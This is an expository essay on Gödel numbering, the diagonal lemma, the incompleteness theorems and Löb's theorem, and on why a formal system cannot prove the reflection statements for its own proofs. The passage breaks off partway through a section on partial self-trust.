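# Self-referential sentences in formal arithmetic and the danger to a system that trusts its own proofs

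## How arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its sentences are only about numbers, addition and multiplication. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that some of these sentences amount to claims about what PA can prove, and that some are true or false depending on whether they themselves have a proof. In 1955 Martin Löb used this to prove that, for any sentence C, if PA proves "if C is provable, then C is true", then PA proves C.

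Anyone who reasons by proof would naturally like to add the assumption that whatever they can prove is true. But Löb's theorem seems to show that, with this assumption, they could use a cleverly built sentence to prove anything. A reasoner who reaches a conclusion this way, through a sentence about its own provability and with no independent grounds, can informally be called "hacked", though logicians don't use the word. Whether the danger is real depends a good deal on how such sentences work, so we first explain how to build them.

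### Proofs as texts that a machine can check

The language of PA has the symbol 0, a stroke ′ for the successor, or next number (so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. The basic axioms are that 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′, plus two similar axioms for multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. Without induction, the basic axioms can't even prove that x + y always equals y + x, as Oberhoff notes in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024).

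Induction is a pattern with one instance for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms. This isn't a problem, because a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence fits the pattern, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from A and A → B to B. For example, to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, the second addition axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and substitution gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. (A fully formal version spells out the logical steps and is longer.) Oberhoff gives a few lines of pseudocode for checking a proof. It goes through the text line by line and rejects it if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, or if the last line isn't the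 sentence to be proved. Otherwise it accepts. The check requires no understanding of numbers and always finishes. "PA proves A" means only that some text passes this check for A.

To look for a proof of A, a machine can run through all finite texts in order and test each one. If A has a proof, the machine will eventually find it. If A has none, the search may go on forever, and however long it has run without finding a proof, we can't tell from that whether one exists.

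A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it doesn't prove. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are never true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, because it can prove a false sentence without proving a contradiction. Gödel's work provides an example, described below.

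### Turning texts into numbers

PA is about numbers and proofs are texts, so Gödel needed a code. The idea has lost most of its strangeness now that computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s, as the philosopher Graham Priest remarks in *Inference* (2021). A version close to Gödel's own appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. Each symbol gets a number: 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for the stroke, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, and so on, with variables starting at 11. To code a string, take the primes in order, raise each to the number of the symbol in that position, and multiply. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is

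2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Decoding works because every number above 1 factorises into primes in only one way. The exponents in 18 = 2¹ × 3² are 1 and 2, which are the numbers for the symbols 0 and ′, so 18 codes the expression 0′. The number 10 = 2 × 5 codes nothing because the prime 3 is missing from its factors.

Numbering formulas does not require primes. Knight (2021), in the lecture notes *The Gödel Incompleteness Theorems*, uses an alphabet of thirteen symbols and reads each formula as a number in base 13. The symbol 0 is the digit one and = is the digit ten, so 0 = 0 is 169 + 130 + 1 = 300. A separator symbol, the digit twelve, marks where formulas begin and end, so a list of formulas also becomes a single number. The list whose only entry is 0 = 0 is 346,644. Since a proof is a list of formulas, every proof has a number too.

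From here on, ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of A's code, which is to say the symbol 0 followed by that many strokes.

### A formula for provability

Once texts are coded as numbers, operations on texts become operations on numbers. In Knight's scheme, the fragment "0 =" has the number 23 and "0" has the number 1. Writing the second after the first means multiplying 23 by 13 and adding 1, which gives 300, the code of "0 = 0". Recognising a formula, an axiom or a step of modus ponens also reduces to arithmetic, but takes more work. Gödel did this work by hand, before there were computers, in what Oberhoff counts as 46 definitions over four pages. Together they make up a program for checking proofs.

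A shorter modern argument uses computability. The relation "p codes a proof of the formula with code x" is computable, since a machine can decode both numbers and check the proof, and PA can express every computable relation. In outline, a finished computation can be recorded as a finite list of states, each following from the one before, and a number can code that list. "The machine accepts this input" then becomes "there is a number coding a record that starts from this input, follows the machine's rules at every step and ends in acceptance". This is a statement about numbers, and confirming it in any particular case takes only sums and products that PA can carry out.

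The upshot is a formula Prf(p, x) that behaves correctly on every pair of actual numbers. If p codes a proof of the formula with code x, PA proves Prf(p, x). If it doesn't, PA proves ¬Prf(p, x). Putting "there is a p" in front gives the provability formula:

□A is short for ∃p Prf(p, ⌜A⌝).

The box is a little misleading, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes, because □A contains the numeral for A's code rather than A itself. Like "there is a prime number greater than 100", □A states that a number with a certain (very complicated) arithmetical property exists.

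PA proves every true numerical instance of Prf and refutes every false one, but only the first half of this carries over to □. If A has a proof, PA proves □A from the number that codes that proof. If A has no proof, PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of A, but PA may be unable to prove the general claim that no number does.

### The diagonal lemma

A sentence about its own provability has to refer to its own code, but it can't contain the numeral for that code. The numeral for n is n + 1 symbols long. Under the usual codings, a sentence's code is far larger than the number of symbols in the sentence, so the numeral would be longer than the sentence.

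W. V. Quine's English version of the liar paradox gets round the same obstacle. Quine took the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and appended it to its own quotation. The resulting sentence contains no "this sentence" and no name for itself. It describes a procedure, and whoever carries out the procedure ends up with that very sentence. Any property can replace falsehood, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* points out. In slightly different words:

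"makes a sentence with property P if you put it after its own quotation" makes a sentence with property P if you put it after its own quotation.

In arithmetic, a formula with a free variable x plays the part of the phrase and the numeral of its code plays the part of the quotation. The general result is the diagonal lemma: for every formula C(x) with x as its only free variable, there is a sentence D such that

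PA proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

The proof here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, with different notation. It starts with an operation on numbers called diag. If n is the code of a formula F(x), then diag(n) is the code of F(n), the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral for n. Under the prime-power code, for example, the symbols in x = 0 have the numbers 11, 5 and 1, so the formula's code is 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5 = 2,488,320. Then diag(2,488,320) is the code of the false sentence that 2,488,320 equals 0, with the number written out in strokes. A machine can compute diag by decoding the formula, substituting the numeral, and encoding the result, so PA has a formula that expresses y = diag(x).

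1. Let B(x) be the formula "diag(x) has property C", or in full ∃y (y = diag(x) ∧ C(y)).
2. B(x) has a code. Call it k.
3. Put the numeral for k into B(x) and call the resulting sentence D. So D is B(k), and it states that diag(k) has property C.
4. Work out diag(k). It is the code of whatever results from taking formula number k and putting k in for x. Formula number k is B(x), so the result is B(k), and that is D. PA proves diag(k) = ⌜D⌝, since this is just the outcome of a computation.
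5. Replace diag(k) by ⌜D⌝ in what D states. PA therefore proves that D holds if and only if C(⌜D⌝) does.

People usually describe this by saying that D "says of itself" that it has property C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this phrase may help intuition but suggests too much. The lemma makes D and C(⌜D⌝) provably equivalent, so they must have the same truth value, but it doesn't make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. The arguments that follow use only this equivalence, and a gloss like "I am not provable" is shorthand for it.

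### The Gödel sentence

For C(x), take "the formula with code x has no proof". The lemma supplies a sentence G for which

PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proved G. Then some number would code the proof, and PA would prove □G by checking that number. PA would also prove ¬□G from G and the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true because it holds exactly when PA has no proof of it.

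Consistency alone does not rule out PA refuting G. Suppose PA proved ¬G. By the equivalence, it would also prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no number does, and PA proves this separately for each of 0, 1, 2, …. PA would then prove that such a number exists while ruling out every candidate. This would be a serious defect but not a contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot use infinitely many separate exclusions.

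An assumption called 1-consistency closes the gap. It rules out this pattern for existential claims about mechanically checkable properties. In terms of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it requires that PA prove no false purely existential sentence, which is a small part of soundness. Gödel assumed a stronger condition, ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

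Some presentations don't make this clear. The slides of Norrish (2025), in *Computability and Incompleteness*, derive both halves from consistency, using the rule that if PA proves □A then PA proves A. The rule holds for PA, but it needs a premise beyond consistency, because a consistent theory can prove □A even when no proof of A exists. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives the rule from the soundness of PA.

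If PA is 1-consistent, it neither proves nor refutes G. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it extends to any 1-consistent theory that has mechanically checkable axioms and contains enough arithmetic. Adding G to PA as an axiom settles G, but the enlarged theory has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem therefore concerns proof in one given system at a time, and doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof. Some theories with less arithmetic are complete, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication.

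The theorem also yields the promised theory that is consistent but not sound, which is PA with ¬G added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because deriving a contradiction from ¬G would amount to proving G in PA, which is impossible. But ¬G is false, so a reasoner who adopted this theory would wrongly believe that PA contains a proof of G, and would never derive a contradiction that exposed the error.

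### Three facts about □

Gödel's argument that G has no proof relied on one general fact about □, that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in PA. Carrying out such arguments inside PA requires two more facts, and the three together are called the derivability conditions.

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. The proof of A has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number passes the check.
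- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end, add B as a last line, and the result is a proof of B.
- PA proves □A → □□A. The reasoning that justifies the first condition is itself reasoning about numbers, and PA can reproduce it.

The first two take a few lines each. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that the last one takes "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering". Knight sketches it as an induction on the length of the proof of A, which builds, line by line, a second proof that each line of the first is legitimate.

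The condition "if PA proves A, then PA proves □A" is a rule that can be used only once we have a proof of A. The condition □A → □□A is a theorem of PA with □A as a hypothesis, so it can be used within an argument even when nobody knows whether A has a proof. Neither condition gives A → □A, the claim that if A is true, it has a proof. G is a counterexample. If PA proved G → □G, it would also prove ¬G, since it proves G → ¬□G, and 1-consistency rules this out. None of the conditions gives □A → A either.

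David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated a first, rather awkward set of conditions in a 1939 textbook, for one particular proof. The present list comes from Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), where the three are scattered among five numbered requirements. Later authors number them differently. The conditions state how much an argument may assume about □, but they don't define provability. Another exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows that the formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three, though it holds of unprovable sentences as well as provable ones.

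### Henkin's question

The diagonal lemma works for any formula, so it works for provability as readily as for unprovability. It gives a sentence H for which

PA proves H ↔ □H.

H is usually read as "I am provable". In June 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed a short problem from the logician Leon Henkin about a formula of this sort. The formula expresses the provability of the formula with a certain code number, and that code number is its own. Henkin asked whether it is "provable or independent" in the system.

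The argument used for G doesn't settle H. If PA proves H, then it also proves □H, which agrees with H. If PA doesn't prove H, then □H and H are both false, and again there is no contradiction. The English sentence "this sentence is true" can likewise be called true or false without contradiction. One might expect such a sentence to be independent, since a proof would seem to have nothing to start from except the sentence itself.

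Henkin left out a third possibility, that PA refutes H. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), think he probably saw why this can be ruled out. If PA refuted H, it would prove ¬□H, which states that H has no proof in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that H has no proof would amount to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that if it is consistent.

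Halbach and Visser also find "a certain naiveté" in Henkin's question. There are many ways to code formulas, many formulas that might count as expressing provability, and many ways to build a sentence that refers to its own code. In 1952 nobody had reason to expect the same answer for all the resulting sentences, and *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* traces how far their properties depend on these choices. Henkin was asking about a sentence that seems to claim only that it has a proof. The equivalence H ↔ □H is not enough to single out such a sentence, because 0 = 0 also satisfies it, since PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0). Löb answered that PA does prove the sentence Henkin had in mind.

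## How a sentence about its own provability forces a conclusion

Löb's 1955 paper ends with a puzzle in ordinary English that uses the same reasoning as his theorem. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, states the puzzle with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." The following argument about this sentence, called S, seems to prove that Santa Claus exists.

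1. Suppose S is true.
2. Then things are as S describes them, so if S is true, Santa Claus exists.
3. From steps 1 and 2, Santa Claus exists.
4. Step 3 depends on the supposition in step 1. Without the supposition, we have shown only that if S is true, Santa Claus exists.
5. But that is S itself. We have therefore proved S, and S is true.
6. From steps 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) credits Löb and Peter Geach, both writing in 1955, with the first versions that use only truth. Löb added his at the suggestion of his paper's referee, Henkin. Löb's paradox came out of his theorem, whereas Gödel had started from an old paradox and arrived at a theorem. Johan van Benthem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's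 *Notes to Curry's Paradox*, calls this a "strange anti-parallel".

Any other claim, even an obviously false one, could replace the claim that Santa Claus exists. The argument never uses "not", unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Some logics block the liar paradox by weakening the rules for negation, but in several of them Curry's paradox can still be used to prove any claim.

Besides ordinary logic, the argument needs two principles about truth. Step 2 goes from "S is true" to S, and step 5 goes from S to "S is true". Both seem too obvious to question.

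### Why arithmetic has no formula for truth

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) for which PA proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma would then supply a sentence S such that

PA proves S ↔ (True(⌜S⌝) → 0 = 1).

The six steps above would become a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. So if PA is consistent, no such formula exists.

Suppose we drop the requirement that PA prove anything about the formula and ask only that True(x) hold of the codes of true sentences and of nothing else. This fails too. Since 0 = 1 is false, the right-hand side of the equivalence is true exactly when True(⌜S⌝) is false, that is, when S is not true. S would then be true if and only if it wasn't. So no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, which is Tarski's theorem. A formula can pick out the provable sentences, and Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates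 in Coq*, takes this contrast to indicate "a substantial gap between truth and provability".

English does have a word for truth, so Tarski's theorem doesn't tell us what is wrong with the argument about Santa Claus. Tarski's own approach, which Priest describes in *Inference*, uses a hierarchy of languages. Each language can describe truth only for sentences of the one below it, so no sentence can refer to its own truth. Other logicians keep the two principles about truth and change the logic instead. Many of them object to step 3, which uses the supposition twice, once to get the conditional in step 2 and once to apply it. We don't need to choose between these views for arithmetic, because the paradox can't be stated there.

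### Replacing truth with provability

If we replace "true" with "provable in PA", the sentence can be written down after all. For any sentence C, the diagonal lemma applied to the formula "if the formula with code x is provable, then C" gives a sentence L such that

PA proves L ↔ (□L → C).

L is the Löb sentence for C. For C we can take 0 = 1, or any other sentence of arithmetic.

Step 5 still works, because the argument has proved L outright by that point, and if PA proves L, it also proves □L. Step 2 fails because it would have to go from □L to L, and none of the derivability conditions allows this. If PA did prove the reflection statement □L → L, we could copy Curry's argument almost word for word and reach C.

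Löb's proof does not assume that L is true if PA proves it (□L → L). If PA has a proof of L, it also has a proof of □L → C, because PA proves that L and □L → C are equivalent. PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves □L. C then follows by modus ponens. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □C.

Curry's argument had "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists" at this stage. We have "if L is provable, then C is provable", which is weaker. To get from "C is provable" to C, we need one reflection statement, □C → C.

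### The proof line by line

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. The proof uses all three derivability conditions: necessitation (if PA proves A, it proves □A), distribution (□(A → B) → (□A → □B)) and internal necessitation (□A → □□A).

The table follows Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, with small changes to notation and layout. Every line is a theorem of PA, assuming that PA proves □C → C.

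| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → C) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → C)) | Line 1, necessitation |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → C) | Line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | Distribution |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □C) | Lines 3 and 4, logic |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □C | Lines 5 and 6, logic |
| **8** | **□L → C** | **Line 7 and the assumption □C → C** |
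| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8, logic |
| 10 | □L | Line 9, necessitation |
| 11 | C | Lines 8 and 10, modus ponens |

Only line 8 uses □C → C. Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence C, whether or not C is true and whether or not PA can prove it.

The blog post *Löb's Lemma* treats these opening lines as a separate result and adds the converse, □C → □L. C implies □L → C, which is equivalent to L, so any proof of C extends to a proof of L. Together, the two directions show that L is provable exactly when C is.

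Löb's theorem also has an easy converse. If PA proves C, then PA proves □C → C, because a conditional follows from its consequent. So PA proves the reflection statement □C → C exactly when it proves C.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. Henkin's sentence H satisfies H ↔ □H, so PA proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. Löb at first applied the method only to Henkin's problem. In a footnote, he credits the referee, who may have been Henkin, with suggesting the general theorem.

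The theorem looks odd enough that a reader may suspect an error in its eleven-line proof. Bailitis checked the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, starting from a provability formula that Paulson had constructed there for a computer-checked proof of Gödel's theorems.

### Three choices of C

Let C be 0 = 0. PA proves this from its axioms for equality, so it also proves □(0 = 0) → 0 = 0. By the theorem, PA proves 0 = 0, which we already knew. The Löb sentence L is "if L is provable, then 0 = 0", and PA proves it because it proves 0 = 0.

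Let C be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Yudkowsky points out that if we could prove in PA that "if PA proves C, then C is true", we could put that proof into line 8 and get a proof of C. So we can't first prove in PA that PA is reliable about the conjecture and leave the proof of the conjecture itself for later.

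PA could prove the reflection statement for Goldbach's conjecture if it could prove its own consistency. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can confirm this by checking every pair of smaller primes. PA can also prove that if the conjecture is false, then PA refutes it. So if PA proved the conjecture and the conjecture were false, PA would both prove and refute it, and would be inconsistent. All of this reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, then the reflection statement holds.

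That brings us to 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, because 0 is not the successor of any number. The reflection statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is therefore equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem now gives:

If PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1, and so PA is inconsistent.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also holds for systems other than PA. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, a page from McGill University, notes that it applies to ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which are enough to develop all the ordinary mathematics in textbooks.

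The Löb sentence L for 0 = 1 is a Gödel sentence, because its defining equivalence, L ↔ (□L → 0 = 1), simplifies to L ↔ ¬□L. By the lemma above, PA proves that L is provable exactly when 0 = 1 is provable. PA therefore proves that L is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which may make it less mysterious. Suppose PA proves □C → C. Then PA with the extra axiom ¬C proves ¬□C. The sentence ¬□C states that PA has no proof of C, which is equivalent to PA with ¬C added being consistent, since a contradiction from ¬C would give a proof of C. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to this theory too, so it must be inconsistent. Therefore PA proves C.

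### What the danger is

Every sentence of arithmetic has a Löb sentence. For "1 + 2 = 5", it is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5". L is harmless if PA is consistent, because PA proves L only if it also proves 1 + 2 = 5, which a consistent PA doesn't.

The trouble starts when a theory vouches for its own proofs. Take any theory that includes PA and has mechanically checkable axioms, and let □ be a standard formula for provability in that same theory. Then:

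- If the theory proves □C → C for one particular C, it proves C.
- If the theory proves □C → C for every C, it proves every sentence and is inconsistent.

A single reflection statement can make a theory inconsistent. If the theory proves the reflection statement for 0 = 1, it proves 0 = 1, and every other sentence follows.

In both results, □ must refer to provability in the theory that does the proving. Suppose we add to PA every statement of the form "if PA proves C, then C". If PA is sound, the new axioms are all true, so the enlarged theory is consistent. This is possible because the axioms assert the soundness of PA, not of the enlarged theory.

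Refusing to consider sentences like L doesn't help, because the diagonal lemma builds L from ordinary arithmetic, so L is already in the language. The eleven lines of the proof abbreviate a finite text, so a machine that searches all finite texts for proofs will reach the full version even if no one presents it. Presenting the proof to the machine only shortens the search. Banning L alone wouldn't help either, since "L and 0 = 0" works just as well, as do infinitely many other variants.

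A reasoner can be "hacked" in this sense only if it already accepts "if I can prove C, then C is true" as a premise in its own proofs. That premise lets it prove C, even if C is false and it has no other evidence for C. An agent that acts on what it proves would then act on the mistake.

The same difficulty arises for informal proof. Suppose a reasoner holds that whatever it can establish, by any sound means, is true, and that whatever it has established is something it can establish. Both principles seem to follow from the meaning of "establish". Take the sentence "if I can establish this sentence, then C". If the reasoner can establish it, then it is true, so C follows. This argument establishes the sentence itself, so the reasoner can establish it, and C follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is a version of the Knower paradox, which dates from 1960. It needs no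 arithmetic and no derivability conditions beyond the two principles. Löb's theorem is more surprising because it gets the same result from much weaker assumptions, with a reflection statement only for C and none for L.

### Why true reflection statements have no proof

If PA is sound, every reflection statement □C → C is true. If PA proves C, then C is true and so is the conditional. If PA does not prove C, then □C is false, and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. Yet by Löb's theorem, PA proves □C → C only when it proves C.

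Most people would justify trusting PA by arguing that it is sound. Its axioms are true, and each rule leads from true lines to true lines, so by induction every line of every proof is true. But PA allows induction only for properties that a formula of PA can express, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula expresses "line n is true", so this argument can't be written out in PA. Löb's theorem goes further and rules out every other argument in PA as well.

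Nonstandard numbers give another way to see the point. The axioms of PA were meant to describe 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they fit other structures too. Some contain all the ordinary numbers plus nonstandard numbers, which come after every ordinary one. You can't reach a nonstandard number from 0 in any ordinary number of steps, but the structure still satisfies all the axioms of PA, including induction. The axioms can't exclude these structures, because no set of axioms in first-order logic can express "you reach every number from 0 in finitely many steps".

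By Gödel's completeness theorem (1930), PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms. If PA doesn't prove a sentence C, then by Löb's theorem it doesn't prove □C → C either, so in some structure □C holds and C fails. Since □C means that some number codes a proof of C, this structure has an element p that satisfies the formula Prf(p, ⌜C⌝). PA proves of each ordinary number 0, 1, 2, … that it does not code a proof of C, so p must be nonstandard, and we could never finish decoding it into lines of text.

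PA can't distinguish such an element from the code of a real proof. If PA proved □C → C, then C would have to hold even in structures where the only "proofs" of C are of this kind.

Arbital gives a similar explanation but words it misleadingly. It blames the paradox on the assumption that provable sentences are true, and asks how that assumption can be false. If PA is sound, the assumption is true for the ordinary numbers. It fails only in the nonstandard structures, which is enough to make it unprovable. Priest makes a related point in *Inference*. Those who blame Curry's paradox on the truth principles hold that some instances of them are not true, whereas all the reflection statements are true. He thinks the usual comparison between the paradox and the theorem omits this difference.

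### A faulty proof that 2 = 1

Yudkowsky's blog post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) ends with a puzzle that relies on the deduction theorem, a standard result of logic: if a theory proves F using an extra assumption H, then the theory alone proves H → F.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
2. By the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C holds for every C.
3. In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□C → C, which means that every unprovable sentence is true.
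4. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

The mistake comes no later than step 2. Let C be 2 = 1 and suppose PA is consistent. Then □C is false, so □C → C is true. But C is false, so (□C → C) → C is false.

The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is that PA *proves* □C → C. To use the deduction theorem, we would need a derivation of C in PA with □C → C added as an assumption. To see why the proof of Löb's theorem doesn't give us such a derivation, we can treat □C → C in the table as an assumption that PA may not be able to prove. Lines 1 to 7 don't use it, so they still hold. Line 8 follows from line 7 and the assumption, and line 9 follows from lines 1 and 8, so our derivation of L depends on the assumption.

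Line 10 then fails. It uses necessitation, which lets us go from a proof of L in PA to a proof of □L, where □L means that L is provable in PA alone. But we have only proved L in PA plus an extra assumption, which gives us no reason to think that PA could prove L without that assumption.

In the comments under *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, readers Douglas Knight and Larry D'Anna found the faulty step, which is step 8 in the cartoon's numbering. D'Anna also thought it was enough to say that the deduction theorem doesn't apply, and he called both diagnoses correct.

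The restriction on necessitation is easy to overlook. A comment under *Löb's Lemma* gives the example of adding to PA an axiom stating that PA is consistent. The enlarged theory proves this axiom, but it doesn't prove that PA proves it. If it did, then by the second incompleteness theorem it would also prove that PA is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem does have a correct version as a single formula, with a box on each side:

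PA proves □(□C → C) → □C.

If we put 2 = 1 for C, we get the harmless statement that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 2 = 1.

### "Cannot assert its own soundness"

The same blog post opens with the claim that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This follows from Löb's theorem if asserting soundness means proving the system's own reflection statement for every sentence C. PA cannot express "everything PA proves is true" as a single sentence, because it has no formula for truth. The closest it can come is the infinite list of reflection statements, one for each C.

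The claim holds even if the theory has the statements as axioms instead of deriving them. For example, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that is equivalent to "PA with A as an extra axiom is consistent". If we add A to PA, the resulting theory proves its own consistency in two lines, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. We therefore can't avoid the result by adding a theory's own soundness as an axiom instead of trying to prove it.

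Soundness alone doesn't harm a theory, and people can trust PA without contradicting themselves, though the wording may suggest otherwise. PA is sound if its axioms are true, and a person who believes this can say so without inconsistency because they don't have to be reasoning within PA.

A later post, *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*, states the lesson more cautiously. It needed a correction because it mixed up soundness and consistency. The two are easy to confuse because consistency is the reflection statement for 0 = 1, while soundness requires the reflection statements for all sentences. The title's "simply" undersells Löb's theorem, which tells us exactly which reflection statements PA can prove. The second incompleteness theorem is enough to show that PA can't prove all of them, since it can't prove the one for 0 = 1.

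This limit applies even to a modest amount of self-trust. Yudkowsky considers the claim that PA is right about simple sums, so that if PA proves "x + y = z", then x + y really is z. The claim covers false sums such as "1 + 2 = 5" as well as correct ones. PA proves the reflection statement for each correct sum. But because PA refutes "1 + 2 = 5", the reflection statement for that sum is equivalent to the consistency of PA. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that it is right about addition in general, even though every sum it proves is correct.

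In 2023 readers argued over whether the original claim follows from Löb's theorem. One who thought it didn't substituted a false sentence F for C in the formula □(□C → C) → □C and arrived at □(¬□F) → ¬□F, which looks harmless. Because F is false, □F → F simplifies to ¬□F, but he wrongly replaced the final □F with ¬□F as well. The correct result is □(¬□F) → □F, so if the system proves that F is unprovable, it also proves F. He also objected that self-trust implies only that every sentence is provable, which he didn't see as a contradiction. Others replied that "every sentence" includes both a sentence and its negation.

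He also asked, in effect, why we should trust Löb's theorem if no system can prove that its own proofs are reliable, since we prove the theorem in just such a system. We can accept a proof because its premises are true and its steps are valid, without also needing a theorem that all proofs of this kind are reliable. For each sentence S that PA has proved, it also proves the reflection statement "if S is provable, then S". PA fails to prove this statement only for sentences it can't prove.

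## The case for limiting what a system trusts

PA can't justify trusting its own proofs, but adding all of PA's reflection statements as axioms gives a stronger theory that can justify trusting PA's proofs. This suggests that anyone who reasons by proof should accept unseen proofs from a weaker theory, but not from their own.

Trusting the unseen proofs of a stronger theory is no safer than trusting one's own. Suppose a theory T proves "if S proves C, then C" for some theory S, and also proves that S can prove whatever T can. Then T proves "if T proves C, then C", so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

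Writers on AI often call this relation between theories "trust". In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one proof system trusts another about a statement if the first proves the conditional "if the second proves the statement, then the statement is true". A system can trust itself in this sense only "when it already knows the answer". *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the general rule that mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound.

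### A ladder of theories

Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA plus every statement "if PA proves C, then C". Let T₂ be T₁ plus every statement "if T₁ proves C, then C", and continue in the same way.

If PA is sound, every theory on this ladder is sound. Whatever PA proves is true, so each axiom we added to get T₁ is true. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so all the theorems of T₁ are true. That makes the axioms we added to get T₂ true as well, and the argument repeats for as many steps as we like.

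Each theory is also strictly stronger than the one below. T₁ proves that PA is consistent, because one of its axioms is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T₁ doesn't prove its own consistency, but T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent. No theory on the ladder proves all of its own reflection statements, since any theory that did would be inconsistent.

The ladder helps a reasoner who starts with a strong theory and wants to trust weaker ones, but not one who starts with PA and wants to move up, because PA can't prove that T₁ is sound. Anyone who moves from PA to T₁ adopts a new assumption, and their reason for adopting it is a belief that PA is sound, which PA can't prove.

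Alan Turing studied ladders of this general kind in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and continued them past the finite stages. After T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on comes a theory with the axioms of all of them. It proves the reflection statements for every one of them but not its own, so we can add those too and keep climbing. Turing hoped to overcome incompleteness this way, and in one sense he did. He showed that if a true sentence states that every number has some mechanically checkable property, some ladder contains a proof of it just after the first infinite stage. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true sentence of arithmetic, using reflection statements with a variable in them ("for every n, if the theory proves that n has property P, then n has property P").

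To define a theory at an infinite stage, we need a mechanical description of all the stages below it, and the same stage has many such descriptions. Turing's proof chooses a description with the desired sentence built into it. We can tell that this description is a good one only if we already know that the sentence is true, so moving to higher stages doesn't give us a general way to find out what is true.

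### Why trust in the parts doesn't add up to trust in the whole

PA can prove that much of its own reasoning is sound. For every finite set F of PA's axioms and every sentence C, PA proves "if C follows from F, then C".

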